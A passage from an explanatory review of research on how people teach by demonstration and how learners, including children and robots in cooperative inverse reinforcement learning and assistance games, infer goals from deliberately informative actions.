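On the way to the third goal, people who were showing swerved more often than people who were simply doing the task, although the model predicted that the two would look alike. Ho and colleagues suggest that the people showing were trying to signal that they were heading directly for that goal.

### Detours and loops

The second experiment used the coloured grid described earlier. The 58 people in the analysis had first worked through all eight reward functions as learners, so they had a better idea than most demonstrators of what an observer would not know. The researchers then told everyone which colours were safe. They also told half the participants that another person would watch their moves and have to apply what they learned to a different grid.

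People who were just doing the task took efficient routes. Those showing it spread their visits more evenly over the colours, and they stayed on coloured tiles slightly more once they had reached one (87 per cent of visits against 82). They also looped back over squares they had already visited, averaging 1.38 revisited squares against 0.10 in the other group, which matched the model's oddest prediction. Even a standard IRL algorithm learned the rewards better from the showing group.

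The two groups earned about the same number of points. Neither steps nor safe tiles reduced a player's score, so a detour took only a little time. The experiment shows that people will make informative detours when they lose no points by doing so, but not whether they would give anything up to make them.

Experiment 1a in Ho and colleagues' *Communication in Action* appears to be the same coloured-tile experiment. Both papers report recruiting 60 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and excluding two because of missing data. *Communication in Action* also calls the earlier paper a preliminary version of the work. If the two experiments are the same, the evidence that people detour and loop to teach a reward function comes from 29 people who were asked to show it.

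### Risky jumps

Ho and colleagues ran a further experiment in which teaching could lose the demonstrator points. They asked 41 of the 80 participants to teach a partner by showing. Participants lost 1 point for each step and 10 for landing on a red tile, and they earned 50 for reaching the goal. Green "jumper" tiles sometimes carried a person over the next tile. Strong jumpers worked three times in four and weak ones worked one time in four. The strength varied between rounds, and the demonstrators always knew which kind they had. Members of the showing group won 50 points if their partner gave the right answer and lost 50 if the partner got it wrong.

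A demonstrator can show how well they jump by jumping repeatedly over harmless tiles, so that the observer can count the successes. They can also show it by choosing to jump over a red tile. A strong jumper loses an average of 10 × 1/4 = 2.5 points on such a jump, and a weak one loses 10 × 3/4 = 7.5. Someone who jumps when a detour of a few steps would avoid the danger therefore probably expects to succeed. Even a failed attempt is informative, but only to an observer who considers what the person was trying to do.

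People who were showing made about 0.7 more jumps per round than the other group, and the odds that a jump was risky were about 2.7 times as high. A simulated demonstrator who expected the observer to do nothing but count successes jumped more than usual but took no extra risks. So people seem to plan for an observer who reasons about intentions, as the showing model assumes. But the stakes favoured teaching, because a right answer from the partner was worth 100 points more than a wrong one. A jump that lost 2.5 points was therefore worth making if it raised the partner's chance of being right by more than 2.5 percentage points.

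For both tasks, Ho and colleagues also fitted two planning models to each person's moves. One model assumes the person is only doing the task, and the other assumes the person is also trying to change an observer's beliefs. The second model has three extra parameters, which by chance alone would improve the fit score (a likelihood-ratio statistic) by about 3 per person.

| Average improvement in fit per person | Asked to do the task | Asked to show it |
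|---|---|---|
| Coloured tiles | 3.5 | 13.5 |
| Jumper tiles | 4.5 | 32.4 |

For people who were just doing the task, adding an observer to the model did not improve its fit beyond chance with the coloured tiles. With the jumper tiles, it improved the fit by a small but statistically significant amount. Some of these people may have been demonstrating slightly without being asked, or the extra parameters may have captured some other habit. Either way, the literal model does not always exactly fit people who are just doing the task.

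### Teaching with examples

The evidence on teaching concepts is older and covers more kinds of material. In the rectangle game, Shafto and colleagues had 18 students choose pairs of points to teach a learner where a rectangle lay. When the students picked points inside the rectangle, 87 per cent were in the corners, adjusted for area, compared with 50 per cent for an even spread. When they picked points outside it, 97 per cent were in the band nearest the edge, compared with a third for an even spread.

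Thirty other students taught causal structures among three variables by choosing two variables to switch on. Their choices correlated with the teaching model's predictions at 0.94 to 0.97. The model fit less closely when 28 students taught a category of lines of varying length by each picking three cards out of 27. It predicted one short line, one medium and one long, whereas random draws would most often give three medium lines. Nearly half of the students chose as predicted, and the model still described the whole group's choices far better than random sampling did.

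Shafto and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment by Avrahami and others, in which adults taught categories of semicircles that varied in size and in the angle of a line. They tended to avoid examples near the hard-to-see boundary between categories, as the model predicts. Children seem to choose helpful examples too. In a study by Rhodes, Gelman and Brickman, six-year-olds teaching a fact about dogs tended to choose a golden retriever, a dalmatian and a collie over three dalmatians.

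Rules about strings of text are closer to something a person might want to teach a computer. For *Pedagogical learning*, Ouyang and Frank asked people online to teach a friend four such rules, such as that a string must be exactly five digits. The 39 people in the analysis made up their own examples and labelled whether each one fit the rule. Many used near misses. For example, a teacher might follow 12345, which fits, with 1234, which doesn't, so that the two differ only in what matters to the rule. When Ouyang and Frank grouped strings that were within two edits of each other, they found 3.3 groups per set of examples, compared with about 5 expected by chance. Of the 130 groups, 102 began with a string that fits the rule.

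This order is informative, and a learner that treats the examples as an unordered set would miss that information. People did not use near-miss pairs in the rectangle game. They put their outside points close to the edge but not close to their inside points. So a likelihood model built from one teaching task may fit another badly.

In *Teaching Recombinable Motifs Through Simple Examples*, Ham, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied a harder task, in which teachers could give only one example. They asked 151 people to design strings of ten orange and green beads, each meant to teach an apprentice three short patterns contained in the string. Teachers could earn a bonus if the apprentices learned well. A pedagogical sampling model described their choices better than a random pick from all the valid strings, but did not fully account for them. To teach the patterns 00, 100 and 101, for instance,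 people were more likely to produce 0010010100, where the three patterns appear one after another from the left. The model gave a higher probability to 1000000101, where they do not. The model fit better when it included an expectation that learners read from left to right, but that expectation without pedagogical sampling fit worse.

When Ham and colleagues gave the strings to 295 learners, people learned more patterns from the human examples than from the model's. The teachers evidently knew something about their audience that the standard equations leave out. A lesson designed for someone who reads from left to right may therefore confuse a machine that doesn't.

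### How good the teaching is

How much a pragmatic learner can infer from an omission depends on α, the teacher's selectivity. Ho and colleagues estimated α in the showing group for each of the eight reward functions on the coloured grid. The best-fitting value was 1 for five of them, and 5, 10 and 20 for the other three. For the text rules, a learner that assumed α = 1 did no better than a literal one, and higher values helped, so those teachers may have been more selective. The models differ in other ways, so their values of α are not strictly comparable. But these results don't support using one high value everywhere, let alone the unlimited α that would make a single pavement crossing conclusive.

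Some of the teaching was poor. In *Pedagogical learning*, 6.6 per cent of the examples had the wrong label, and some people gave only one example for each rule. Participants received no extra pay for being helpful. Ouyang and Frank suggest that errors may be especially harmful to a pragmatic learner, who expects help and so looks for a reason behind every example, including the mistakes.

Teachers can also fail to foresee how a learner might interpret their examples. Ouyang and Frank showed each set of examples to ten other people and asked them to guess the rule. For the five-digit rule, some guessed that the digits had to be in increasing order. Someone who types 12345 as a typical string of digits probably hasn't considered that possibility.

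The teaching assumption makes this sort of mistake worse. Of the 100,000 five-digit strings, only 252 have strictly increasing digits. If 12345 is the only example, a learner that assumes strong sampling favours "increasing digits" over "any five digits" by about 400 to 1, before considering how plausible each rule was to begin with. One round of the teaching equations with α = 1 squares that ratio, to nearly 160,000 to 1, because a teacher who meant "any five digits" would have foreseen the confusion and picked something like 58432.

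The grid experiments made such mistakes less likely. Ho and colleagues trained people in the learner's role, gave them a short list of possible reward functions, told them exactly what to convey, and rewarded them for conveying it. The results are good evidence that people can teach selectively under these conditions, but weaker evidence that an untrained person would do so with a kitchen robot they haven't been asked to teach.

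### What adult observers infer

To test whether observers expect to be taught, researchers need to hold the evidence fixed and change only what observers believe about its origin. Shafto and colleagues did this with the lines of varying length. They showed 84 people three lines from a category and asked how likely other lengths were to belong to it. Teachers had chosen some of the triplets, and the rest were random draws. For each kind of triplet, the researchers told some people that a teacher had picked the lines and told others that the lines were random.

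People who believed that a teacher had picked the lines accepted a narrower range of lengths. This was reasonable, because a teacher would have shown the extremes, so anything well beyond them is probably outside the category. The people who accepted the narrowest range saw random triplets but believed a teacher had chosen them. Random triplets tend to bunch around the middle, and these pragmatic learners, given examples from a literal source, apparently mistook the bunch for the whole range.

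Ho and colleagues separated the two influences in the same way. Observers watched recorded moves from the coloured grid, made by a person who had been either doing or showing the task, and judged whether each colour was safe. Only some observers were told beforehand that the demonstrator was trying to communicate. Watching someone who was showing the task multiplied the odds of a correct judgement by about 1.5, while being told that the demonstration was communicative multiplied them by only about 1.14. An observer who would otherwise be right 80 per cent of the time would be right about 86 per cent of the time with the first effect and about 82 per cent with the second.

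Telling observers that the demonstration was communicative raised their confidence by 3.6 points on the rating scale, about as much as showing them a better demonstration did (3.3 points). The increase was not reliably smaller when the demonstrator had only been doing the task. Believing they were watching a lesson therefore made observers considerably more confident but only slightly more accurate.

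In the jumper task, Ho and colleagues assigned 320 observers to the 80 demonstrators and asked whether the jumpers were strong or weak in each round. The odds of a correct answer more than doubled when the demonstrator was showing, but telling observers this had no effect on their accuracy or confidence. The researchers point out that there were only two possible answers, compared with eight reward functions on the coloured grid, and that knowing the demonstrator's intent may have added little to what the demonstrations already revealed. Their simulated observers showed the same pattern.

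Even when people make pragmatic inferences, they may need a reminder of what teaching is like. In the causal task of Shafto and colleagues, suppose someone twice switches on the same one of three variables, and all three come on each time. The first variable might cause both of the others, or it might cause the second, which causes the third. A teacher with the chain in mind would have switched on the middle variable to reveal the chain. Learners who believed a teacher had made the choices favoured the explanation that the first variable caused both of the others, while learners who believed someone had been exploring had no clear preference.

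Other predictions held only for people who had just been teachers themselves. When one of the two trials in the causal task had a surprising result, learners who had not taught in the experiment did not use the teacher's choices to explain it. In the rectangle game, the prediction was that a learner who sees one point inside and one outside would place the inside point near a corner. People who had taught first tended to do this, while those who had only been told about a teacher tended to do the opposite.

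The necklace learners provide a further reason for doubt. They knew that a teacher was supposed to have made each string for them, but they recovered an average of only 0.99 of the three patterns. A simulated literal learner, which assumed random sampling, recovered 1.17 from the same kind of evidence. People did slightly worse than this learner even with strings that human teachers had made. This does not prove that people were reading literally, because the simulated learner could weigh all 220 possible sets of patterns without error, which no person could do. But any pragmatic inferences people made were not enough to compensate for their other limits.

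### Children and the toy with four functions

The clearest evidence that observers learn from what a demonstrator leaves out comes from young children. In *The Double-edged Sword of Pedagogy*, Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues gave 85 preschoolers a toy that could squeak, light up and play notes, and that had a hidden mirror. For one group, the experimenter said she would show how the toy worked, made it squeak and left the child to play. A helpful teacher who knew the toy would have demonstrated everything it could do, so a child who assumes she is teaching should conclude that squeaking is all it does.

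The other groups had less reason to draw that conclusion. In one, the experimenter gave the same demonstration but stopped immediately afterwards, saying she had to go and do something. In another she seemed to discover the squeak by accident, and in a third she demonstrated nothing. On average, the taught children tried 4.0 different kinds of action, compared with 5.3 to 6.2 in the other groups, and found 0.7 of the three remaining functions, compared with 1.2 to 1.3.

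The interrupted lesson is the most useful comparison because those children heard the same words, received the same attention and saw the same squeak as the taught children. They differed only in having a reason to think the lesson was unfinished, and they explored more. The taught children reasonably inferred that they had seen everything the toy did, but they were wrong, because the experimenter had deliberately held back three functions.

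Bonawitz and colleagues then tested whether children draw the same conclusion from a lesson addressed to someone else. Of 64 more preschoolers, some were taught directly, while others overheard the experimenter teaching another child or their own parent. A fourth group watched her squeak the toy for her own amusement. Children who overheard a lesson for another child explored almost as little as those taught directly, finding an average of 0.75 other functions compared with 0.50. Those who overheard a lesson for their parent found 1.31, and those who watched the experimenter play found 1.00.

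A careful pragmatic learner should do this, because a lesson leaves out what its intended pupil already knows or doesn't need, so its omissions are informative only to someone in a similar position. Children may also have paid less attention when the pupil was a parent. Bonawitz and colleagues cannot rule this out entirely, but they note that children in both groups were equally likely to learn the squeak.

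Zsoldos and Király (2025), in *Pedagogy Does Not Necessarily Constrain Exploration*, repeated three of the original conditions within a larger study of 148 Hungarian preschoolers. They built a new toy, also with four functions, and varied which one the experimenter demonstrated. The averages were very close to the earlier ones.

| | Kinds of action, after a lesson | Kinds of action, after an interrupted lesson | Other functions found, after a lesson | Other functions found, after an interrupted lesson |
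|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonawitz and colleagues | 4.00 | 5.30 | 0.72 | 1.30 |
| Zsoldos and Király | 4.44 | 6.16 | 0.72 | 1.34 |

Taught children tried significantly fewer kinds of action than the other experimental groups. They also found fewer functions, but that difference (p = 0.044) missed the stricter threshold Zsoldos and Király had set because they were testing two contrasts. The taught group did, however, find significantly fewer functions than children who had seen no demonstration. Teaching had no effect on how long children played. Bonawitz and colleagues had found shorter play in their first experiment but not their second, so that part of the original result looks unreliable. Zsoldos and Király also cite a direct replication by Shneidman and colleagues that found less exploration after teaching.

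In their new condition, the children played until they had discovered a function for themselves, and the experimenter then said, "This is how this toy can be played with!" These children explored about as much as those who had seen no demonstration. The teaching assumption can explain this, since the adult had not chosen which function the child would find and so had not passed over the others. The evidence is not entirely consistent, because when Zsoldos and Király pooled the demonstrated and self-discovered cases, children tried fewer kinds of action after hearing teaching language.

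Teaching can also make children keep trying an action that fails. Ho and colleagues discuss an experiment in which Butler and Markman let preschoolers see a block pick up paperclips like a magnet. The experimenter put the block on the clips by accident, deliberately while tidying up, or after saying "Look, watch this". The children then received similar blocks that were not magnetic. Four-year-olds who had been told to watch made more attempts to pick up clips than those in the other two groups. Those two groups did not differ from each other, so it mattered that the adult was demonstrating the action and not just doing it deliberately. Three-year-olds did not show this pattern. The four-year-olds who were taught explored more, while the taught children in the squeaky-toy experiment explored less, but both groups kept trying what the adult had shown them.

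### How an action comes to look like a message

In most of these experiments, someone told the observers that they were being taught or made it obvious. Outside the laboratory, observers may have to judge from the action alone. Loops and detours could show that someone is demonstrating, since they make little sense if the person is only trying to get the task done. Royka and colleagues found in 2022 that people were more likely to see repetitive movements as communication when no goal in the world easily explained them.

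However, inefficiency alone is not enough to make a movement seem communicative. In *Communicating through Acting*, Gong, Jiang and colleagues showed 30 students one-second clips of an actress making everyday movements, such as drinking from a mug. Her movements stayed the same whether the mug was in her hand, on the table within her reach, or missing. The students rated how communicative each clip was from 1 to 7, and decided for themselves what "communicative" meant.

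The clips with no object scored lowest, at 3.87, compared with 4.23 when the object was in her hand and 5.29 when it was within reach but untouched. This suggests that people were not simply looking for actions that achieve nothing. Only 42 per cent of the students' descriptions correctly identified the intended action when the object was missing, compared with 85 per cent when it was on the table. Gong and colleagues conclude that an action looks most like a message when the observer can recognise its ordinary purpose and see that the person is not pursuing it efficiently. By that reasoning, someone who steps back and forth on a safe tile will look like a teacher only to an observer who already has some idea of where they are trying to go.

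## When the machine acts alongside the teacher

In most of the experiments so far, people taught because a researcher asked them to, and some researchers paid them more for teaching well. Ho and colleagues' later model assumed that a demonstrator wants to inform the observer, and used the weight κ to set how much. Neither the experiments nor the model explains why someone with a robot at home would make the effort to teach it. One reason is that the robot will later help them, and it can help more if it knows what they want.

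### A shared reward that only one player knows

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes this situation as a game. The paper starts from two faults in the simple plan of having a robot infer a person's reward function and adopt it. First, a robot that watches someone make coffee every morning would come to want coffee itself, when it should learn to make coffee for that person. Second, making a cup of coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach a robot to make one. A better lesson would also show where the spare coffee is and what to do if someone leaves the pot on the heat.

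In an *assistance game*, a human and a robot act in the same Markov decision process. The reward R(s, a_H, a_R; θ) depends on the state, both players' actions and a parameter θ for what the human wants. The human knows θ from the start, while the robot has only a prior over it. Both players see the state and each other's actions, and both receive the same reward. The best solution is the pair of policies, one for each player, that earns the most reward on average.

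This game doesn't reward teaching or learning directly, so a lesson is worth giving only if it changes what the robot does afterwards. Suppose the grass in the park is allowed, and the robot will run ten errands across the park for the person. As before, a shortcut over the grass saves 1 unit of effort, and a literal learner that sees the person take the pavement will also keep to the pavement, now on all ten errands. If the person crosses the grass, the robot takes the shortcut every time and saves 10 units. The person should therefore cross the grass even if getting to it takes them nearly 10 units of effort. With only one errand, the lesson would be worth 1 unit, and with none it would be worth nothing. The robot's later usefulness sets the value of informing it, so no separate weight like κ is needed.

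### Why an expert demonstration is not the best one

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues then asked whether a human should ever demonstrate a task by simply doing it well, as most IRL methods expect. In their example, the human demonstrates for one round and the robot then works alone for one round. The human wants paperclips and staples, with each paperclip worth θ and each staple worth 1 − θ, and the robot initially treats every θ from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The human makes two items in any combination. The robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each.

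An expert who ignores the robot makes two staples if θ is below 1/2, two paperclips if it is above 1/2, and one of each only if it is exactly 1/2. A literal learner that sees two staples therefore makes 90 staples. If it sees one of each, it concludes that θ is 1/2 and makes 50 of each.

Now suppose θ is 0.49. Two staples are worth 1.02 to the human and the robot's 90 staples are worth 45.9, for a total of 46.92. One of each is worth 1 and the robot's 50 of each are worth 50, for a total of 51. By giving up 0.02 in the demonstration, the human gains 4.1 later. One of each is the better choice whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (roughly 0.45 to 0.55). In that range, behaving like an expert is not the human's best response, even when the robot expects an expert. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to break the assumption of expert demonstration.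 In this example, though, teaching raises the average total over all values of θ only from 69 to about 69.3, because few preferences fall in the range where it helps.

They also compared the two kinds of demonstration in a simulated navigation task. The human steered the robot around a grid for the first half of each run, then the robot started from a random place and acted alone. The robot was a literal learner, using the path-level IRL method of Ziebart and colleagues. One simulated human collected as much reward as possible. The other gave up some reward to follow a path whose mix of features was close to what the robot would expect from someone with that reward function.

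In the run the paper illustrates, the expert went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned where that spot was and little else. The instructive demonstrator visited both areas of high reward. Over 500 random reward functions, the instructive demonstrations gave the robot more accurate estimates of the reward function, and it lost less reward when it acted on them. The robot learned best from these demonstrations when it expected a moderate amount of noise. It learned nothing if it expected pure noise. If it expected perfection, many reward functions predicted the same path, so the human could not show the robot which of them was right.

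As in Brown and Niekum's machine teaching, an algorithm that knew the robot's learning method produced these demonstrations.

### When each player allows for the other

A robot that expects instructive demonstrations can learn more from them, and a human who knows this can teach differently again. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, looked for the point at which the two stop adjusting. They describe it with two equations:

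P(a_H | s, b, a_R, θ) ∝ exp(β Q(s, b, a_H, a_R; θ))

b′(θ) ∝ P(a_H | s, b, a_R, θ) b(θ)

The first is the human's choice rule. It is the Boltzmann rule again, but Q is now the team's expected total reward and depends on b, the robot's belief about θ. In this version, the human sees the robot's action a_R before choosing. The second is Bayes' rule, which gives the robot's new belief b′ using the human's choice rule as the likelihood model.

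Each equation depends on the other. The team's expected reward depends on what the robot will do next, which depends on b′, so the human needs to know how the robot will interpret each action before choosing one. But the robot's interpretation depends on how the human chooses. A *pragmatic-pedagogic equilibrium* is a choice rule and an interpretation that are consistent with each other. The method works backwards from the end of the task and finds such a pair at every step.

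The equations resemble those of Shafto and colleagues, whose teacher wants the learner to believe the truth. Here the human wants dinner cooked and teaches only as far as that helps. The model requires the human to know what the robot currently believes. Fisac and colleagues assume that people can estimate this from the robot's behaviour, and they treat errors in the estimate as part of the noise in the human's choices.

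One test of the idea used a simulated kitchen. The human wants a particular meal but cannot or will not say which. Either player can chop vegetables or slice bread, but only the robot can purée tomatoes or toast bread. In one example, the human wants soup, but the robot initially believes the human wants salad. On the second turn, the human does nothing. A pragmatic learner infers that someone who wanted salad would have added spinach, so it switches to soup. A literal learner sees the same behaviour and fails to work out the recipe.

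With four possible recipes and a robot that started with equal belief in each, the team cooked the right meal this often:

| Human's rationality | Standard IRL | Pragmatic-pedagogic equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

In the standard IRL column, the human acts as though the robot's inferences don't matter and the robot reads the actions literally, so the comparison changes both players at once. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan et al., 2018) varied them separately in a similar task with four recipes. Averaged over four kinds of robot, the team succeeded 94 per cent of the time when a simulated human taught and was perfectly rational, and 91 per cent when the human taught but was noisy. When the human did not teach, the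 figures were 70 and 41 per cent, so most of the gain came from the teaching. With a teaching human, a literal robot that expected perfect rationality did as well as the pragmatic robots.

### Competing conventions

Like the teaching equations, the equilibrium equations can have more than one solution. Fisac and colleagues give the example of a human who can press a blue or a red button to ask for a blue or a red object. The human can press the button that matches the object they want, but pressing the other button is an equally good solution. If the human expects the robot to fetch the red object when they press blue, they should press blue whenever they want red. The robot must know which convention the human is using, and the reward function doesn't determine this.

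Doing nothing has the same ambiguity. In Fisac and colleagues' kitchen task, it meant that the human wanted soup. In one of the games that Malik and colleagues solved, the human waits to signal that they want a sandwich, because someone who wanted soup would have reached for the tomatoes. A robot that applied the first interpretation to the second task would make soup for someone who wanted a sandwich.

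Researchers who train machines to cooperate often have a program play with copies of itself, which lets the copies settle on arbitrary codes. According to *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021), such codes fail with partners who weren't in the training and can prevent machines from coordinating with people. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) gives an example in which two players who cannot communicate each pull one of ten levers and earn a reward only if they choose the same one. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Copies trained together would agree on one of the nine. Strangers cannot tell the nine apart and would match only one time in nine if they chose among them, so they should both pull the tenth.

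People often solve such problems by choosing whatever stands out, which the economist Thomas Schelling called a focal point. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026), the language model DeepSeek V3.2 tried this when it had to match a partner's choice among several equally good options, including those numbered 2 to 10. It picked 6, reasoning that people tend to meet in the middle. That works only if the partner also looks for a middle. If one player picked 5 and the other 6, they would earn 0.02 instead of 1.

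The card game Hanabi suggests how much people rely on conventions. Players see their partner's cards but not their own, and can communicate only by giving hints about colour or number. *The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) calculates the chance that each card someone played would fail, given only the literal content of the hints and the visible cards. In human pairs, the predicted failure rate was 31 per cent, but only 5 per cent of plays failed. When people played with AI partners, the predicted rate was 39 per cent and 23 per cent failed.

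The difference was greatest for cards that no hint had pointed to. Human pairs failed on 22 per cent of these, against a literal prediction of 69 per cent. People with AI partners failed on 84 per cent, worse than the literal prediction of 72 per cent. Perhaps they read a meaning into the hints that wasn't there, though the data can't confirm this. The human pairs came from an online community with a published system of conventions, so they were probably better at using hints than casual players.

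Players who have never met could also start from the literal meaning of an action and reason upwards, as in the equations of the teaching models. Fukushima and colleagues examined programs trained in roughly this way. The first level interprets its partner's actions almost literally, and each higher level treats its partner's past actions as coming from the level below. Compared with the first-level programs, the fifth-level programs played cards that looked riskier on a literal reading (a predicted failure rate of 24 per cent instead of 8) but failed less often (2 per cent instead of 6).

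### A ceiling on what a literal learner can believe

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) applies the same upward reasoning to a task in which literal learning leaves the human stuck. A human and a robot are building a four-block shape, either low or tall, and only the human knows which. They have already stacked two blocks. The low shape needs two more at the side, while the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top. The human places the third block and the robot places the last. Each correct block earns a point and each wrong one loses a point.

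Let b be the robot's initial probability for the low shape. Someone who wants the low shape, and is thinking only of the building, always puts the third block at the side. Someone who wants the tall shape can put it in either place, so they choose the side half the time. When a literal learner sees a block go to the side, it computes

P(low | side) = b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b / (1 + b)

This is the park calculation again, with the side block in place of the pavement, and b = 1/2 again gives 2/3. The literal learner's belief in the low shape can't go higher than the formula's value, because the formula is already for a human who never makes a mistake, and a side block is the strongest evidence for the low shape that the human can give. More generally, if k actions are equally good for the true goal and m are equally good for its rival, an action that suits both can raise the literal learner's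 belief in the true goal to at most mb / (mb + k(1 − b)).

After the human puts a block at the side, the robot will put the last block at the side too only if it thinks the low shape is more likely. That requires 2b / (1 + b) to exceed 1/2, so b must be above 1/3. Suppose b is 0.2 and the human wants the low shape. If the human puts a block at the side, the robot's belief in the low shape rises only to 1/3, so it puts its block on top and completes the tall shape. If the human puts a block on top, the robot becomes certain that they want the tall shape and completes it by putting its block at the side. The human has no other useful move. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call the robot *incorrigible* in the short term, meaning that the person cannot correct it in time. This problem depends on the task being nearly over. In a longer task, a literal learner could keep gathering evidence, as it did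 from repeated pavement crossings.

### One round of reasoning about teaching

Their solution follows the stages of Ho and colleagues' showing model, except that the pedagogic demonstrator tries to change beliefs only as a way to earn points. The real robot acts as a pragmatic learner by working out what a literal learner and a pedagogic demonstrator would do.

The imagined literal learner is slightly noisy, so it usually places the block it thinks best but sometimes doesn't. With b = 0.2 and a rationality of 1 for this learner, it follows a side block with another side block 34 per cent of the time, and a top block with another top block 12 per cent of the time. The pedagogic demonstrator can therefore expect these points:

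| | Block at the side | Block on top |
|---|---|---|
| Human wants the low shape | 0.68 | −0.24 |
| Human wants the tall shape | 1.32 | 1.76 |

The two placements were equally good for someone building the tall shape alone, but the top is now better for someone thinking about the robot, because it makes the goal clear. If the pedagogic demonstrator always takes the better option, a side block can only mean the low shape. The pragmatic learner becomes certain of the goal as soon as it sees a side block, and it finishes the low shape. This holds for any starting belief above zero, so the ceiling no longer applies.

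The argument works only if the imagined learner sometimes makes mistakes. If it always placed the block it thought best, it would complete the tall shape at b = 0.2 whatever the human did. The human would then have no reason to prefer either placement, and the learner could infer nothing from the choice. As the imagined learner becomes more reliable, the human's preference shrinks exponentially, so the human has to choose correspondingly more precisely for the placement to remain informative.

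Even with the numbers above, the human must be quite precise for pragmatic learning to help. Under the Boltzmann rule, the pragmatic learner's belief in the low shape after a side block is 0.31 if the human's rationality is 1, slightly below the literal ceiling of 0.33. The belief rises to 0.53 at a rationality of 3, 0.71 at 5 and 0.95 at 10.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this single round yields the best possible pair of strategies under three conditions. Every goal must have its own signals, so that no action is a best choice for two different goals. After any signal, the team must still be able to get as much reward as if the robot had known the goal from the start. Finally, the proof applies in the limit where both players are perfectly rational.

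The first condition requires at least as many distinct human actions as there are goals. It also fails for the blue and red buttons if pressing either one does nothing by itself. A human who ignored the robot would press them at random, so the presses would reveal nothing about the goal that later rounds could use. The paperclip game fails the second condition, because the human with θ = 0.49 had to give up 0.02 to send the message.

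When the conditions hold, the number of steps in the calculation grows only in proportion to the number of goals times the number of actions available to each player. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac checked the result without human participants, by computing both learners' beliefs in the block task across a range of starting beliefs and levels of rationality. They also argue that a pragmatic robot gives people more control because it responds more to what they do. They say this holds even when people don't teach as expected, in reply to the objection that such a robot depends too heavily on their doing so.

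### What it costs to solve larger games

Outside this special class, assistance games are hard to compute. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simplified the problem by imagining a single planner who doesn't know θ and gives instructions to both players. This turns the game into a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), in which a single decision-maker cannot see part of the state. But at every step the planner has to choose a rule for what the human should do under each possible θ. With three human actions and six recipes, there are 3⁶ = 729 such rules. Each can be combined with any of three robot actions, which gives 2,187 options per step.

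Malik and colleagues found that the planner doesn't need to search through these rules. The human knows θ, and during planning the algorithm has access to the robot's response to each human action, so it can calculate what the human would do under each θ. It then has to search only the robot's three actions. With three recipes and two ingredients, this cut the time for an exact solution from 395 seconds to 0.11. The older method ran out of memory with four recipes, while the new one solved games with six recipes in about 0.3 seconds. The method also works for humans who make mistakes, as long as their choices depend on the values of their actions.

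They then ran a pilot study in which 12 people, 10 of them with a technical background, cooked with two virtual robots. The researchers told participants that one robot was a student who expected to be taught and that the other would learn by observing. The difference in success between the robots was not significant overall (p = 0.08), but the student robot did significantly better in the hardest version, with five recipes. Ten of the 12 participants preferred the student robot. Many said they had behaved much the same way with both robots, and one said that with either robot she picked ingredients to rule out the wrong recipes as quickly as possible. So some people may teach a robot even when told that it doesn't expect to be taught. But each task lasted only two steps, which made teaching easy to plan.

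In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) studied repeated games in which the human's preference may change each round. In each round, the human takes one action and the assistant responds. They gave efficient learning algorithms for both players whose average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. They also proved that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false.

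Their analysis treats coordination as a separate difficulty, because the players have to learn a common code while they play. Under the prescribed algorithm, the human rarely changes plans, which gives the assistant time to learn what each action means. The players learn faster if they already share a code for the assistant's policies. The guarantee assumes that the human follows the algorithm, which an ordinary person would not do.

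Larger systems avoid the search for an equilibrium by fixing a model of the human in advance and training the machine to respond to it. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) did this in a version of the building game Minecraft. The assistant helps someone build a house without seeing the plan, and there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans, so no single action could identify the right one. AssistanceZero trains a neural network to predict both the plan and the person's next action, and uses these predictions to search for helpful moves.

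Laidlaw and colleagues based their model of the human largely on recordings of five people building houses in 18 sessions, half of them alone and half with an experienced player as their assistant. They found that models that only maximised reward, including one that approximated a Boltzmann-rational human, predicted these people's actions poorly and built much faster than they did. Models that imitated the recordings predicted better but built too slowly, so the researchers combined imitation with planning. A model like this doesn't assume outright that people's actions are either random samples or deliberate teaching. If people act differently when they have a helper to inform, the assistant can learn that from the sessions with a helper.

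With this simulated human, the assistant built about 26 per cent of the house and cut the human's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate the experienced player built about 3 per cent. Real participants rated the AssistanceZero assistant 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for a human expert. They were particularly impressed by how the AssistanceZero assistant responded to corrections. After a person broke one or two wrongly placed blocks, it would break the other wrong ones itself.

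Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models in a similar game where the actions are messages, one model plays the user, and another judges whether the task was done. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that plays such a game without further training. According to the paper, existing methods for solving assistance games don't work when goals and messages are in ordinary language. The assistant instead keeps a short list of guesses about what the user means, weights each by how well it fits the conversation, and looks only a step or two ahead. It asks a question if the expected improvement from the answer outweighs the drawback of asking.

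On a set of household tasks with users simulated by a language model, it satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of users' preferences, compared with 44 per cent for a model trained specifically to ask clarifying questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. When users could easily correct a wrong answer afterwards, it often answered straight away and learned from the correction.

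## Which wrong assumption costs more in theory

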